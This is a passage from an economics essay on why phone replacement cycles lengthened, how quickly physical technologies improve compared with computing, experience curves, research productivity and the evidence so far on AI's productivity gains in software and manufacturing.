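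Surveys of people who bought a new phone are ambiguous. In a Counterpoint survey cited by SellCell, respondents could give several reasons for changing phones. Battery performance was a reason for 75% and screen damage for 55%, while only 24% mentioned image quality and 13% said the old phone was too slow. If people usually replace phones because parts wear out or break, better batteries and tougher glass would lengthen the cycle. But the answers also fit the view that new phones offer little, since more people would presumably mention the new features if they were a great advance.

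If people wait to replace their phones because the ones they have are good enough, owners of premium phones should wait longest. In India the reverse seems to be true. SellCell reports that owners of premium phones there replace them every 2 to 2.3 years, while owners of entry-level phones wait 3.5 to 5 years. This suggests that money matters more than satisfaction, at least in India. Counterpoint, however, says that owners of premium phones generally keep them longer.

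Counterpoint also credits durable construction, longer software support and strong resale values for the long lives of Apple and Samsung phones. Longer support removes one reason to replace a working phone, because a phone without security updates becomes risky to use. A strong resale market can shorten each owner's cycle while lengthening the life of the phone itself. If an owner can sell an old phone for $300, an $800 replacement costs $500 after the sale, which should encourage the owner to buy one sooner. The old phone then stays in use longer with somebody else.

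Smaller improvements probably account for some of the increase after 2018, but the evidence doesn't show how much. For the earlier years, the end of subsidies is at least as good an explanation, and it has nothing to do with technology.

### Fewer sales without less service

Whatever the cause, a longer replacement cycle means factories can make fewer phones for the same number of owners. Suppose a billion people always own one phone each. If they replace it every 2.4 years, they buy 417 million phones a year. If they replace it every 3.7 years, they buy 270 million, which is 35% fewer.

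This would appear in factory statistics as a 35% fall in output. If workers still made the same number of phones per hour, hours would also fall by 35%, so measured labour productivity would not change. But each hour of factory work would provide 54% more years of phone use (3.7 / 2.4 = 1.54). A $600 phone would cost its owner $162 per year of use, down from $250.

The service gets slightly worse because people are using older phones. If owners replace phones at a steady pace, the average phone in use is half a cycle old, so its age rises from 1.2 to 1.85 years. Between 2010 and 2018, the average new smartphone in the United States improved by about 17% a year, judging by the price estimates of Aizcorbe and colleagues. At that rate, an extra 0.65 years of age leaves the average phone about 10% behind where it would be with the shorter cycle. This loss happens only once, and afterwards the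 phones in use improve as fast as new ones.

A phone can also stay in use after its first owner replaces it. In a 2022 SellCell survey, 57% of iPhone owners and 43% of Android owners said they sold or traded in their old phones, while about 20% of iPhone owners and 31% of Android owners put them in a drawer. Counterpoint reports that the number of smartphones in use grew 2% in 2025, helped by longer cycles and a growing share of phones with a second owner. According to *Phone prices are rising* (Udinmwen, 2026), the shortage has pushed more people towards used phones. The fall in new phone sales in 2026 will therefore reduce phone use by less than it reduces sales.

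Manufacturers shipped 1.27 billion smartphones worldwide in 2025, up from fewer than a billion in 2012, because many more people came to own one. Sales therefore did not fall by 35% after 2013.

### Do phones still improve?

The most direct way to find out whether phones are still improving is to measure how much phone a given amount of money buys. Aizcorbe and colleagues did this by fitting a hedonic model to the prices and features of 1,294 kinds of phone sold in the United States between early 2010 and early 2018. Taking two neighbouring quarters at a time, they estimated

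ln *P* = *α* + *β*₁*X*₁ + *β*₂*X*₂ + … + *δD* + *ε*

Here *P* is the price of a model, and each *X* is a feature such as storage, screen size, camera resolution, processor speed or manufacturer. *D* equals 1 in the later quarter and 0 in the earlier one, and *ε* is whatever the features don't explain. The *β*s measure how much more people pay for phones with better features, and *δ* is the change in price between the two quarters for phones with the same features. If *δ* is −0.04, such phones became about 4% cheaper. The researchers then linked 32 of these changes into an index covering eight years.

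The study found that the average smartphone price hardly changed while phones got much better, so quality-adjusted prices fell 15.5% a year. Working memory grew by 33% a year between 2010 and 2017, storage by 29% and processor speed by 9%.

The estimated price decline depends on the method. When Aizcorbe and colleagues tracked the prices of individual models, weighted by revenue, they found a decline of only 10% a year. When they used the hedonic model but assumed that buyers valued each feature the same way throughout the eight years, they estimated 19.6%. They prefer the estimate of 15.5% because features lose their novelty, as 3G phones did between 2010, when they were advanced, and the arrival of 4G.

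The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a related method for the consumer price index. When shops stop selling a phone, price collectors choose a similar one, and the bureau adds the estimated value of any better features to the old phone's price before comparing the two. It ignores minor changes, such as faster wireless charging. According to its *Measuring Price Change in the CPI*, the bureau has made these adjustments since January 2018 and has published a separate smartphone index since December 2019.

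This index is the closest thing to a test for a recent slowdown. *Smartphones priced at $20 in 2019*, an online inflation calculator, reproduces the index year by year.

| Year | Change in quality-adjusted smartphone prices, % |
|---|---|
| 2021 | −18.5 |
| 2022 | −18.7 |
| 2023 | −18.3 |
| 2024 | −10.2 |
| 2025 | −13.2 |
| 2026, part of the year | −9.7 |

Quality-adjusted prices fell more slowly from 2024, which could mean that improvement has slowed. But any such slowdown came too late to explain the longer replacement cycle. The cycle was longest in 2022 or 2023, when prices were falling even faster than in the 2010s, and it shortened slightly in 2024 as the price declines became smaller.

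Sherwood News' *Smartphones are 12% cheaper than last year* (2026) reports that the index fell 65% between the start of 2020 and April 2026. By this measure, a phone as good as a $699 iPhone 11 should now cost about $245, yet Apple's newest standard iPhone costs $799. Both figures can be right because Apple has put most of the improvement into better phones and little into lower prices. Someone who wants only what the iPhone 11 did may benefit little from the better phones.

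Counterpoint Research (2022) objected to the index for a similar reason. The index had fallen 20% in the year to June 2022, but Counterpoint argued that the real cost of phones was rising. Counterpoint also said that the index omits promotions, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics says it deducts them from the price. The rest of the disagreement is due to quality adjustment, which can make the index fall steeply even when people spend more on phones.

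Hedonic estimates also come only from phones that people bought. Someone who pays $100 more for extra storage shows that it is worth at least $100 to them, but an owner who considers the same phone and keeps their old one adds nothing to the data. Technical progress can therefore be fast by this measure even if most people would hardly notice it in daily use.

Aizcorbe and colleagues warn that falling prices are also an imperfect measure of technical progress, because they depend on profit margins and component costs. The memory shortage shows the effect of component costs. In the year to June 2025, quality-adjusted smartphone prices fell 14.1% and computer prices fell 4.7%, according to Communications Daily's *Smartphone, TV Prices Down Sharply* (2025). In 2026, smartphone prices fell 1.7% in August but rose 0.4% in September and 1.4% in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.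 Computer prices rose in all three months, by 3.8%, 1.4% and 0.5%.

The October rise was the largest monthly increase since the smartphone index began, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026). Its standard error was about 0.8 percentage points, so the true rise may have been much smaller. There is no comparison with October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the agency from collecting prices that month. Phone parts became more expensive in the autumn of 2026, but the phones themselves surely did not get worse.

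Official phone price indices also call for caution because they differ widely between countries. *The mysterious cross-country dispersion in mobile phone price trends* (2019) compares these indices in 12 countries between 2008 and 2018. They were flat in some countries and fell by as much as 25% a year in others. Measurement errors probably explain part of the gap, since many of the same phones sell around the world, but the study could not fully account for it. A slowdown of a few percentage points would be hard to detect with methods whose results differ this much.

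The evidence suggests that phones were still improving quickly in the early 2020s, when people were keeping them longer than ever. They may have improved more slowly since 2024, but there are only two years of price data before a severe shortage, which is not enough to be sure.

### AI features and old phones

Phone makers began to promote AI features heavily in 2024, including tools that edit photos and summarise messages. In the United States, the average age of phones at trade-in still rose, from 3.46 years in 2023 to 3.64 in 2024 and 3.84 in 2025, which suggests that these features did not persuade many people there to replace their phones early. The worldwide replacement cycle shortened by only 0.4 months in 2024, according to Counterpoint. TechInsights attributes that year's steady replacement rate to a recovery of sales in poorer countries.

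These averages can't rule out that AI features mattered to some buyers, since Americans might have kept their phones even longer without them. IDC reports exceptionally strong demand for Apple's iPhone 17, and some of those buyers may have wanted its AI features. But IDC attributes Apple's success in 2026 largely to having secured its memory supply early. So far, there is little sign that AI has made people in general replace their phones sooner.

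One likely reason is that much of the best AI does not run on the phone. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the phone sends it to a large model in a data centre, which sends back an answer. The phone needs only a screen, a microphone and an internet connection. If the company switches to a better model, the owner of a four-year-old phone gets the improvement at the same time as the owner of a new one. Ordinary software updates also add functions to hardware that people already own.

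Such improvements don't appear in the quality-adjusted price of phones, which is calculated from the models on sale and leaves out later changes to phones people already own. They also reduce the reason to upgrade, since the old phone falls behind more slowly. In the earlier calculation, this lowers *v* and lengthens the cycle. Rapid progress in an information good can therefore slow sales of a physical good, even though the people who own it are better off.

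AI that runs on the phone could have the opposite effect. It responds faster and can keep personal data on the device, but large models need a lot of memory, so owners of older phones may have to buy new ones to run them. New phones are more expensive at the moment because AI data centres have taken so much of the world's memory. Counterpoint warns that the shortage is limiting the supply of phones with higher specifications and could delay upgrades. So far, AI's clearest effect on the replacement cycle has been to lengthen it by raising phone prices.

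### Device lifetimes and automated production

Replacement cycles reflect what buyers want and can afford, so they are mainly evidence about diminishing returns in consumption. They are weak evidence about whether AI could make factories more productive. A factory with better software and capable robots might halve the cost of making a phone whether people replaced their phones every two years or every four.

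Cheaper production would also change the cycle. If the price of a phone halved and nothing else changed, the best cycle in the earlier calculation would become 29% shorter, and replacement sales would rise by 41%. Sales would have to double to offset the lower price, so buyers would spend 29% less on phones in total and have more money for other things.

If factory machines lasted longer, their makers would sell fewer replacements for each machine in use, but output would grow faster. Suppose an automated economy has 1,000 robots and builds 300 more each year. If robots last five years, about 200 of the new ones replace worn-out robots, and the stock grows by 100, or 10%. If they last ten years, only about 100 are replacements, so the stock grows by 200, or 20%, and the economy expands twice as fast.

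## Do physical technologies improve more slowly than computing?

Most physical technologies do improve more slowly than computing, but they rarely stop improving. The broadest comparison, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020), sorts about 5 million American patents into 1,757 technologies and estimates how fast the performance of each improves, for instance a motor's power per kilogram. The average rate is 19% a year, but a minority of very fast technologies pulls it up, and more than 60% of technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year. Electric motors improve by 8.8%, batteries by 13.3%, combustion engines by 14.0% and semiconductors by 42.6%. The 20 fastest technologies all involve software. Candles, coat hangers and hand tools are among the slowest, at about 3%.

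Most of these rates are predictions, because only 30 technologies had long records of measured performance. Among those 30, the technologies that improved fast tended to have patents that lie on many of the citation chains connecting other inventions. Singh and colleagues used that relationship to estimate the rates for the rest. The method is probably accurate enough to rank motors below chips in speed of improvement. The software figures are less reliable, because hardly anyone had measured software's performance over long periods.

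Chips complicate the contrast between software and physical goods because they are physical goods themselves, made in some of the most elaborate factories in the world. They improved so fast largely because a smaller transistor does the same job with less material and less power. A car can't shrink the same way because it has to carry people. Parts of the same machine can also improve at very different speeds. Singh and colleagues estimate that the software that monitors and controls combustion engines improves by 176% a year, more than twelve times the rate for the engines themselves.

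The price of AI has fallen faster than the price of chips. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and more competition. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used sales on a large online marketplace for AI models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 70% a year, or a little over threefold. By comparison, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research group.

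These figures describe the price of a fixed level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running leading models on the tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, so people who always wanted the best model paid more. The AI data cover only two or three years, while those for some physical technologies cover decades.

Batteries have one of the better records among physical goods. After inflation, a battery pack cost 92% less per kilowatt-hour in 2026 than in 2010, according to figures from the research firm BloombergNEF in EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). The price fell by about 15% a year, close to the quality-adjusted decline for phones in the 2010s. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) fitted a trend to solar power costs from 1977 to 2009. The trend predicted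 that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, a fall of about 10% a year.

The table converts these rates into the time it takes for cost to halve or performance to double.

| Technology | Period | Time to halve cost or double performance |
|---|---|---|
| AI, cost of a given test score | 2024–2025 | 4–5 months |
| AI, quality-adjusted price | 2024–2026 | 7 months |
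| AI chips, performance per dollar | 2023–2026 | 1.7 years |
| Battery packs, cost | 2010–2026 | 4.4 years |
| Combustion engines, estimated from patents | 1976–2015 | 5 years |
| Household solar electricity, cost trend | 1977–2009 | about 6 years |
| Electric motors, estimated from patents | 1976–2015 | 8 years |
| Hand tools, estimated from patents | 1976–2015 | 25 years |

Batteries improve more slowly than computing, but still quickly. A cost that halves every 4.4 years falls by more than 95% in two decades.

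Physical technologies usually keep improving after a fast start. Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* and found that each one's cost tends to fall exponentially at its own rate, with random ups and downs. Nagy and colleagues found that even the cost of beer follows this pattern, though it falls more slowly than the cost of computers. But researchers mostly collect such data on technologies that succeeded, and people forget the ones that never became cheap, as Clancy points out in *How useful are learning curves, really?*

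Prices can also depart from the trend for years without any change in the technology. Battery pack prices rose 5% in 2026, only the second increase since BloombergNEF began tracking them in 2010. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes the rise to trade disruption and soaring demand for grid-storage batteries. Prices rose 23% for grid-storage packs and 2% for electric-vehicle packs, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). Buyers in North America paid 65% more than buyers in China, mainly because of tariffs, taxes and the cost of building local supply chains. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027.

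### The experience curve

In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that a plane became cheaper to build as the factory built more of them. The experience curve, or Wright's law, expresses this as

cost = *a* · *x*^(−*b*)

Here *x* is cumulative production, the number of units made so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If cost halves after three doublings, *b* is 1/3 and each doubling lowers the cost by about 21%. If the first machine costs $1,000, the second costs $794, the fourth $630 and the eighth $500. According to Clancy, the cost of solar panels has fallen 20% per doubling, close to this curve.

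Costs fall at widely different rates across industries. *The Industrial Explosion* summarises Nagy and colleagues' results as the number of doublings needed to halve the cost, which can be converted into a percentage fall per doubling.

| Industry | Doublings needed to halve cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
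| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |

Some technologies have become more expensive with experience. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026) cites estimates for nuclear power stations that range from a 15% fall in cost with each doubling of experience to an increase in cost.

A reliable cost curve would be more useful here for robots than for any other product, but nobody seems to have one. *The Industrial Explosion* quotes an estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest that the cost of robots halves with every doubling of cumulative production, but ARK does not publish the raw data. The essay also includes a guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. Its other figures suggest slower progress. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. If cumulative production doubled about as quickly, the cost of a robot would have taken about six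 years to halve even on ARK's steep curve, a slower decline than that of batteries.

### Slow progress or slow growth?

The experience curve relates cost to cumulative production, so how fast cost falls each year also depends on how fast cumulative production grows. If cumulative production grows by 3% a year, it doubles in 23 years, and cost on the curve above falls by only 1% a year. If it doubles every year, cost falls by 21% a year.

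A mature good may therefore seem to have run out of improvements when its production is only growing slowly. If automated factories made much more of it, its cost might start to fall quickly again.

The revival would take a few years to begin, because a mature good's cumulative production is large relative to its annual output. Suppose manufacturers have made a million washing machines of some type, including 30,000 last year. If annual output now doubles every year, they make 60,000, 120,000, 240,000 and 480,000 over the next four years. That adds up to 900,000, so cumulative production does not double until early in the fifth year. Three doublings take nearly seven years, which is still far less than 70 years, provided there is demand for 7 million more washing machines.

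### Does more production make goods cheaper?

All of this assumes that increased production causes the fall in cost. Causation could also run the other way, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

Clancy gives an example in which prices fall without anyone learning from production. Suppose scientific advances elsewhere make solar panels 20% cheaper every two years, and each price cut doubles demand. Cumulative production then also doubles every two years. The data fit an experience curve perfectly, with the price falling 20% per doubling of cumulative production, but a government that paid for extra panels would not make them any cheaper.

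Ordinary data can hardly show whether costs fall because factories learn by producing or for other reasons. Nagy and colleagues tested several formulas on 62 technologies by fitting each to the early years of a record and predicting the later ones. Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, predicted best, but a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially over time, was close behind. The two performed similarly because production also grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cost falls at a steady rate *m* and cumulative production grows at a steady rate *g*, the data fit an experience curve with exponent *b* = *m*/*g*, whatever caused the decline. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that the two kinds of forecast usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

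The Second World War provides a better test. The American armed forces bought what the fighting required, largely regardless of price, and production rose and fell abruptly. Ford started making an armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut back sharply the next spring. Hours of work per car kept falling even as output dropped, which suggests accumulated experience mattered more than the current scale of production.

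*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) analysed hundreds of such products and attributed cost declines about equally to experience and to a general trend over time. According to Clancy's summary, experience explained 67% of the fall in hours of work per unit, 40% of the fall in total unit costs and 46% of the fall in contract prices. Products varied widely, so the average may be a poor guide to any one product.

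If half the decline is due to experience, *b* falls from 1/3 to 1/6 in the earlier example, and each doubling of cumulative production lowers cost by about 11% instead of 21%. A mature good that had been getting 1% cheaper a year would get about 11% cheaper a year if its cumulative production began to double annually. That is about half the rate the simple curve predicts, but still much faster than before.

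The wartime result may not carry over to an automated economy, which would start with much more mature products and might need entirely new production methods. Clancy expects learning from production to help mainly where engineers can adjust an established process, and less where they must replace it. The general trend could also change, because it partly reflects research and advances borrowed from other industries, which capable AI might speed up.

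### Is research getting harder everywhere?

The main evidence on research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which measures research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers improve a product by 5% a year, and a generation later it takes 200 to achieve the same 5%, research productivity has halved.

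Research productivity has fallen about as steeply in computer chips as in corn, though chips have improved much faster. For chips, it fell by 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014, while transistor density grew by about 35% a year. For corn, it fell by 6.2% or 9.9% a year, depending on which research is counted, while yields grew by only about 1.4% a year.

Chips and corn differ in how much extra research the next improvement requires. Bloom and colleagues describe this with the equation

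growth rate of *A* = *α* · *A*^(−*β*) · *S*

where *A* is the level of the technology, *S* is research effort and *α* is a constant. When *A* doubles, it takes 2^*β* times as much research to keep improving at the same percentage rate. They estimate *β* at 0.2 for chips, so each doubling of chip density required only about 15% more research. For corn, the lower of two estimates is 4.5, so a doubling of yields would require about 23 times as much. For the American economy as a whole, *β* is 3.4, which means more than ten times as much research for each doubling of productivity. Research productivity fell quickly in chips only because *A* itself was rising so quickly.

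*The Industrial Explosion* lists estimates of *β* from this work alongside experience curves, and presents them as the number of times production must double to halve a cost. But *β* is the number of doublings of research effort, which may grow much faster or slower than production.

The equation gives a rough idea of what abundant AI researchers could do. If AI made research effort a hundred times larger than it would otherwise have been, and kept it there, productivity in the whole economy would eventually be about 3.9 times higher (100^(1/3.4)), which is still an enormous gain. The same calculation for chips gives a ten-billion-fold gain, which would put more transistors on a chip than there are atoms on its surface, so estimates of *β* evidently can't be extended that far beyond past experience.

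According to an essay published by the OECD, economists generally accept that steady percentage gains have needed growing research effort, but they disagree about why. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed American firms' patents over 45 years and found that firms now get more patents for a given amount of research. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and that link did not weaken. However, the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain declined.

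Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that the return on manufacturers' research rose between 1976 and 2018, which counts against the idea that improvements are getting harder to find. They think aggregate productivity stagnated because rivals' inventions now make a firm's own research obsolete sooner. If so, research still produces plenty of improvements, but more of them replace one another.

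Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, because changes in law or company strategy can increase their number without more invention. Transistors per chip and bushels per acre measure physical improvement more directly, so the evidence from Bloom and colleagues seems stronger for the technologies they studied. It is weaker for manufacturing as a whole, where the newer studies are inconclusive.

### Limits on efficiency

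Some improvements run into hard limits. A good large electric motor already turns about 95% of its electricity into motion. To deliver 10 kilowatts, a motor with 80% efficiency draws 12.5 kilowatts, one with 95% efficiency draws about 10.5, and a perfect one would draw 10. No amount of intelligence could cut the 95% motor's electricity use by more than 5% for the same output.

Lighting has more room left to improve, but most of the gain has already been made. An old 60-watt bulb gives about 800 lumens of visible light, and a common LED lamp gives the same amount using about 8 watts. The physical limit for good white light is roughly 300 lumens per watt, so a perfect lamp would need a little under 3 watts. Switching from the old bulb to the LED saves about 52 watts, and future improvements can save only about 5 more.

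A limit on efficiency doesn't limit how many motors a factory can build or how cheaply. Motors can also become lighter, which is one reason Singh and colleagues can estimate steady improvement in a machine that wastes so little energy. Electricity can get cheaper too. If its price halved, the running cost of the 95% efficient motor would fall by 50%, ten times the saving from making the motor perfectly efficient.

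Sometimes a different method avoids the limit. An electric heater turns all its electricity into heat, so nobody can make a more efficient one. But a heat pump, which moves heat indoors from outside, can deliver about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Heat pumps also have a limit, but it is much higher.

Physical limits can flatten an experience curve by restricting how far the cost of materials and energy can fall. Making steel from ore takes a minimum amount of energy to separate the iron from oxygen, however good the furnace is. Suppose a steel product costs $100, of which $30 is for materials whose price never changes, while the other $70 halves with every three doublings of production. The product costs $65 after three doublings, $47.50 after six and $38.75 after nine. The first three doublings lower the cost by 35%, but the last three lower it by only 18%.

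Forecasts that apply one curve to a whole product miss this. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) makes a similar point about clean energy equipment, whose components can become cheaper for different reasons. The $30 in the example could still fall, though, because it pays for mines, furnaces and transport as well as ore and energy, and automation could make those cheaper too.

### How much would physical experiments slow AI-led research?

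Researchers can test a new algorithm by running it on a computer, but they have to charge and discharge a new battery for months. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that some kinds of technical progress might not accelerate until there are many more facilities for physical experiments.

Suppose a battery project takes 12 months, 4 for design and analysis and 8 for tests. If AI did the design and analysis instantly, the project would still take 8 months, so research would go only 1.5 times as fast. Better judgement could help more than faster thinking. If AI also chose experiments well enough to halve the rounds of testing, the project would take 4 months and go three times as fast. More laboratories would let researchers test a hundred designs side by side, but each round would take just as long. Accurate simulation could replace some rounds, at least where scientists understand the physics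 well enough.

Recent progress in AI fits the idea that research moves faster when experiments run on computers. In the 2024–2025 data from Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms made a given level of AI performance about three times cheaper each year. AI chips, which factories have to make and test, improved by only 49% a year in performance per dollar, according to Epoch AI's figures up to 2026. The gap may also be partly because language models are new and companies have invested heavily in finding better algorithms.

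Factories also run physical experiments during normal production. Clancy describes a study of a car plant where two neighbouring parts sometimes fitted together badly. Workers traced the problem to a moulded plastic part whose shape varied, and fixed it by slightly changing the plastic's chemical composition. It would have been hard to find that fault without making a lot of cars.

Once the plant had learned such things, it could pass them on quickly. A second shift started midway through the year and, after a week of training, matched the experienced shift's defect rate on its first full day. AI-run factories could share their discoveries even faster, because instructions for a better process can be easily copied. Waiting for physical experiments would then delay the first factory to make an improvement much more than the thousandth to adopt it.

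## Where has AI raised productivity so far, in software or in factories?

So far, the gains are much easier to see in software. American software companies have raised their productivity quickly since 2017, although economists can't yet separate AI's contribution from that of better software in general. In factories, a large study found that plants using more AI were less productive at first, but that early adopters later grew faster than other firms. The study covers machine vision and similar systems from before ChatGPT, so newer AI may do better or worse.

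### Growth accounting

Economists use growth accounting to divide growth in output per hour into three parts: more skilled workers, more capital per hour of work (capital deepening) and total factor productivity (TFP). Suppose output per hour grows 2% in a year. If equipment and software per hour grow 3%, and their owners receive a third of all income, capital deepening contributes 1 percentage point. If better training contributes 0.3 points, the remaining 0.7 points are TFP growth. Because TFP growth is whatever remains, it includes errors in the other figures as well as technical progress.

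*The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) applies this method to the United States and compares 2010–2019 with the period since 2023. The contribution of capital deepening rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 points a year and that of skills from 0.2 to 0.4, while TFP growth improved only modestly. Most of the recent improvement therefore came from giving workers more equipment and software, and less came from getting more out of the same inputs.

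Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, separate the making of software from its use. Companies that write software may get more of it from the same programmers and computers, which is the production effect. Companies in every industry may also give their workers more software to work with, which is the use effect. Bontadini and colleagues calculate what each effect adds to national growth by multiplying a growth rate by a share of the economy.

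Between 2017 and 2024, software-producing industries made up about 6.3% of the American nonfarm business economy, and their TFP grew 5.6% a year. That gives a production effect of a little under 0.4 points a year. Software capital earned about 6.9% of the economy's income, and software capital per hour worked grew nearly 10% a year, so the use effect was a little under 0.7 points a year. About a third of the use effect came from the software industries' own use of software.

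| US nonfarm business, % or points a year | 2012–2017 | 2017–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Part from making and using software | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| TFP growth | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The software industries make up about 6% of the economy but accounted for more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity (TFP). All other industries together added at most 0.3 percentage points a year. Manufacturing probably added little, since its official TFP fell slightly between 2009 and 2023.

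Software can have such a large effect because it is already a big industry. Steam engines improved by perhaps 3% a year in the late eighteenth century, but the industry that made them had a weight of only 0.2% in the British economy. Bontadini and colleagues calculate that making and using steam engines added just 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1800.

### How much of this is AI?

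These figures cover all software, from payroll programs to video games. Bontadini and colleagues argue that AI's effect is already visible in them, partly because the acceleration began around 2017, when Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But they acknowledge that further research is needed to establish whether AI caused the acceleration. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, and cloud computing and online shopping also spread during these years. Software was already adding 0.4 points a year before 2017, so AI probably accounts for at most the increase of 0.6 points.

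The same economists forecast that AI could eventually add as much as 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth in America and about 0.3 points in Europe. They based these figures on assumptions about how quickly AI improves the making of software, research, designs and other knowledge, and did not include robots.

The national accounts also credit software companies with some capital that their customers use. If a factory buys a server, statisticians count it as the factory's capital. If the factory rents the same computing power through the cloud, they usually record the purchase of a service and count the server as the cloud company's capital. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the capital income credited to software industries therefore comes from computers and programs used in other industries. The true difference between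 software and the rest of the economy may be somewhat smaller than it appears in the official figures.

Profits are weaker evidence of productivity gains. The economist Torsten Slok calculates that the profit margins of the largest technology companies rose from about 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, according to MITSMR Middle East's *AI Productivity Gains Have Yet to Spread Beyond the Technology Sector*. Margins in the rest of the S&P 500 stayed at about 10%. But several of the technology companies sell AI or the computing power to run it, so their profits partly reflect other firms' spending on AI. A firm can also raise its margin by charging more without producing more.

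### Faster coding and the value of software

Coding was among the first kinds of work in which researchers measured gains from AI. In a 2023 experiment, programmers using GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested lines of code, finished tasks almost 56% faster, according to *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025). But Sytsma cites a 2025 study in which AI slowed experienced developers working on complex, realistic tasks, even though they believed it was making them faster.

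Both experiments are out of date. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes how programmers can now hand a whole task to an AI agent that reads and changes files and runs tests on its own. Current gains in coding speed are probably much larger than those in the early experiments.

When AI speeds up coding, a software company's output rises by a smaller factor, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the hours in a project, and the team spends the rest finding out what customers need, reviewing the work and helping people use it. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, the project takes 64% of its former hours, so the team can finish about 1.6 times as many projects. AI can speed up some of the other work too, but output would rise tenfold only if all of it became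 ten times faster.

The value of software to its users may rise even less than the amount written. A company that needs one payroll program saves $50,000 if the price falls from $100,000 to $50,000, but it gains nothing from buying a second one. Statisticians who track the price correctly would record twice as much software per dollar, even though the company's payroll ran as before. Cheaper coding is worth more when it produces programs that nobody could afford to write before, such as one for a single small workshop.

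Customers may also need to change how they work before new software helps them. Bontadini and colleagues call the procedures, training and supplier relationships this requires organisational capital, and they find signs that businesses have not yet invested enough in it to get the full benefit of AI. They add that even a steep fall in AI's price may raise output little if firms use it for tasks that were not limiting output. A furniture factory could get a perfect scheduling program for free and still make no more chairs if the varnish takes eight hours to dry and there is no room for more drying racks.

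### Which industries use AI?

The newest national figures come from the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, which runs every two weeks. In the second half of October 2026, 25.0% of businesses with employees reported using AI, up from 17.3% in early November 2025. Both figures are from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that reproduces the bureau's data. The bureau reworded its question in October, but the reported rate changed by only 0.4 percentage points between the last survey with the old wording and the first with the new.

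AI use varies greatly by industry. In early May 2026, 19.8% of all businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 39.7% in information, which includes software companies, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and only about 14% in retail. In a more detailed survey from the winter of 2025–26, agriculture, transport and construction lagged and manufacturing was in the lower half, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

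Firms that use AI use it mostly for office work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 52% of these firms used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. Fewer used it in production, distribution and supply chains. Workers with generative AI used it mainly to write, analyse documents and search for information, tasks that are a small part of most welders' or bricklayers' jobs.

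Job advertisements show a similar divide. Baily and colleagues report that 31% of those in the information sector mentioned AI or related skills in May 2026, compared with 7% across all sectors.

The Census figures probably overstate how much AI is used in physical production. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. It now asks about AI use in any business function, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes. A furniture maker that uses a chatbot to write advertisements therefore counts as an AI user, even if it doesn't use AI to make furniture.

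Manufacturing ranks higher in data from the finance company Ramp, which tracks what its business customers pay AI companies, than in the Census survey. It comes third among seven industries in Ramp's data, behind information and finance, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Construction comes second to last. The manufacturers that use Ramp may not be typical, and its data leave out free tools and AI built into other software. The Census survey is more representative, so manufacturing as a whole probably lags.

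AI has often made little difference to the results of firms that use it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

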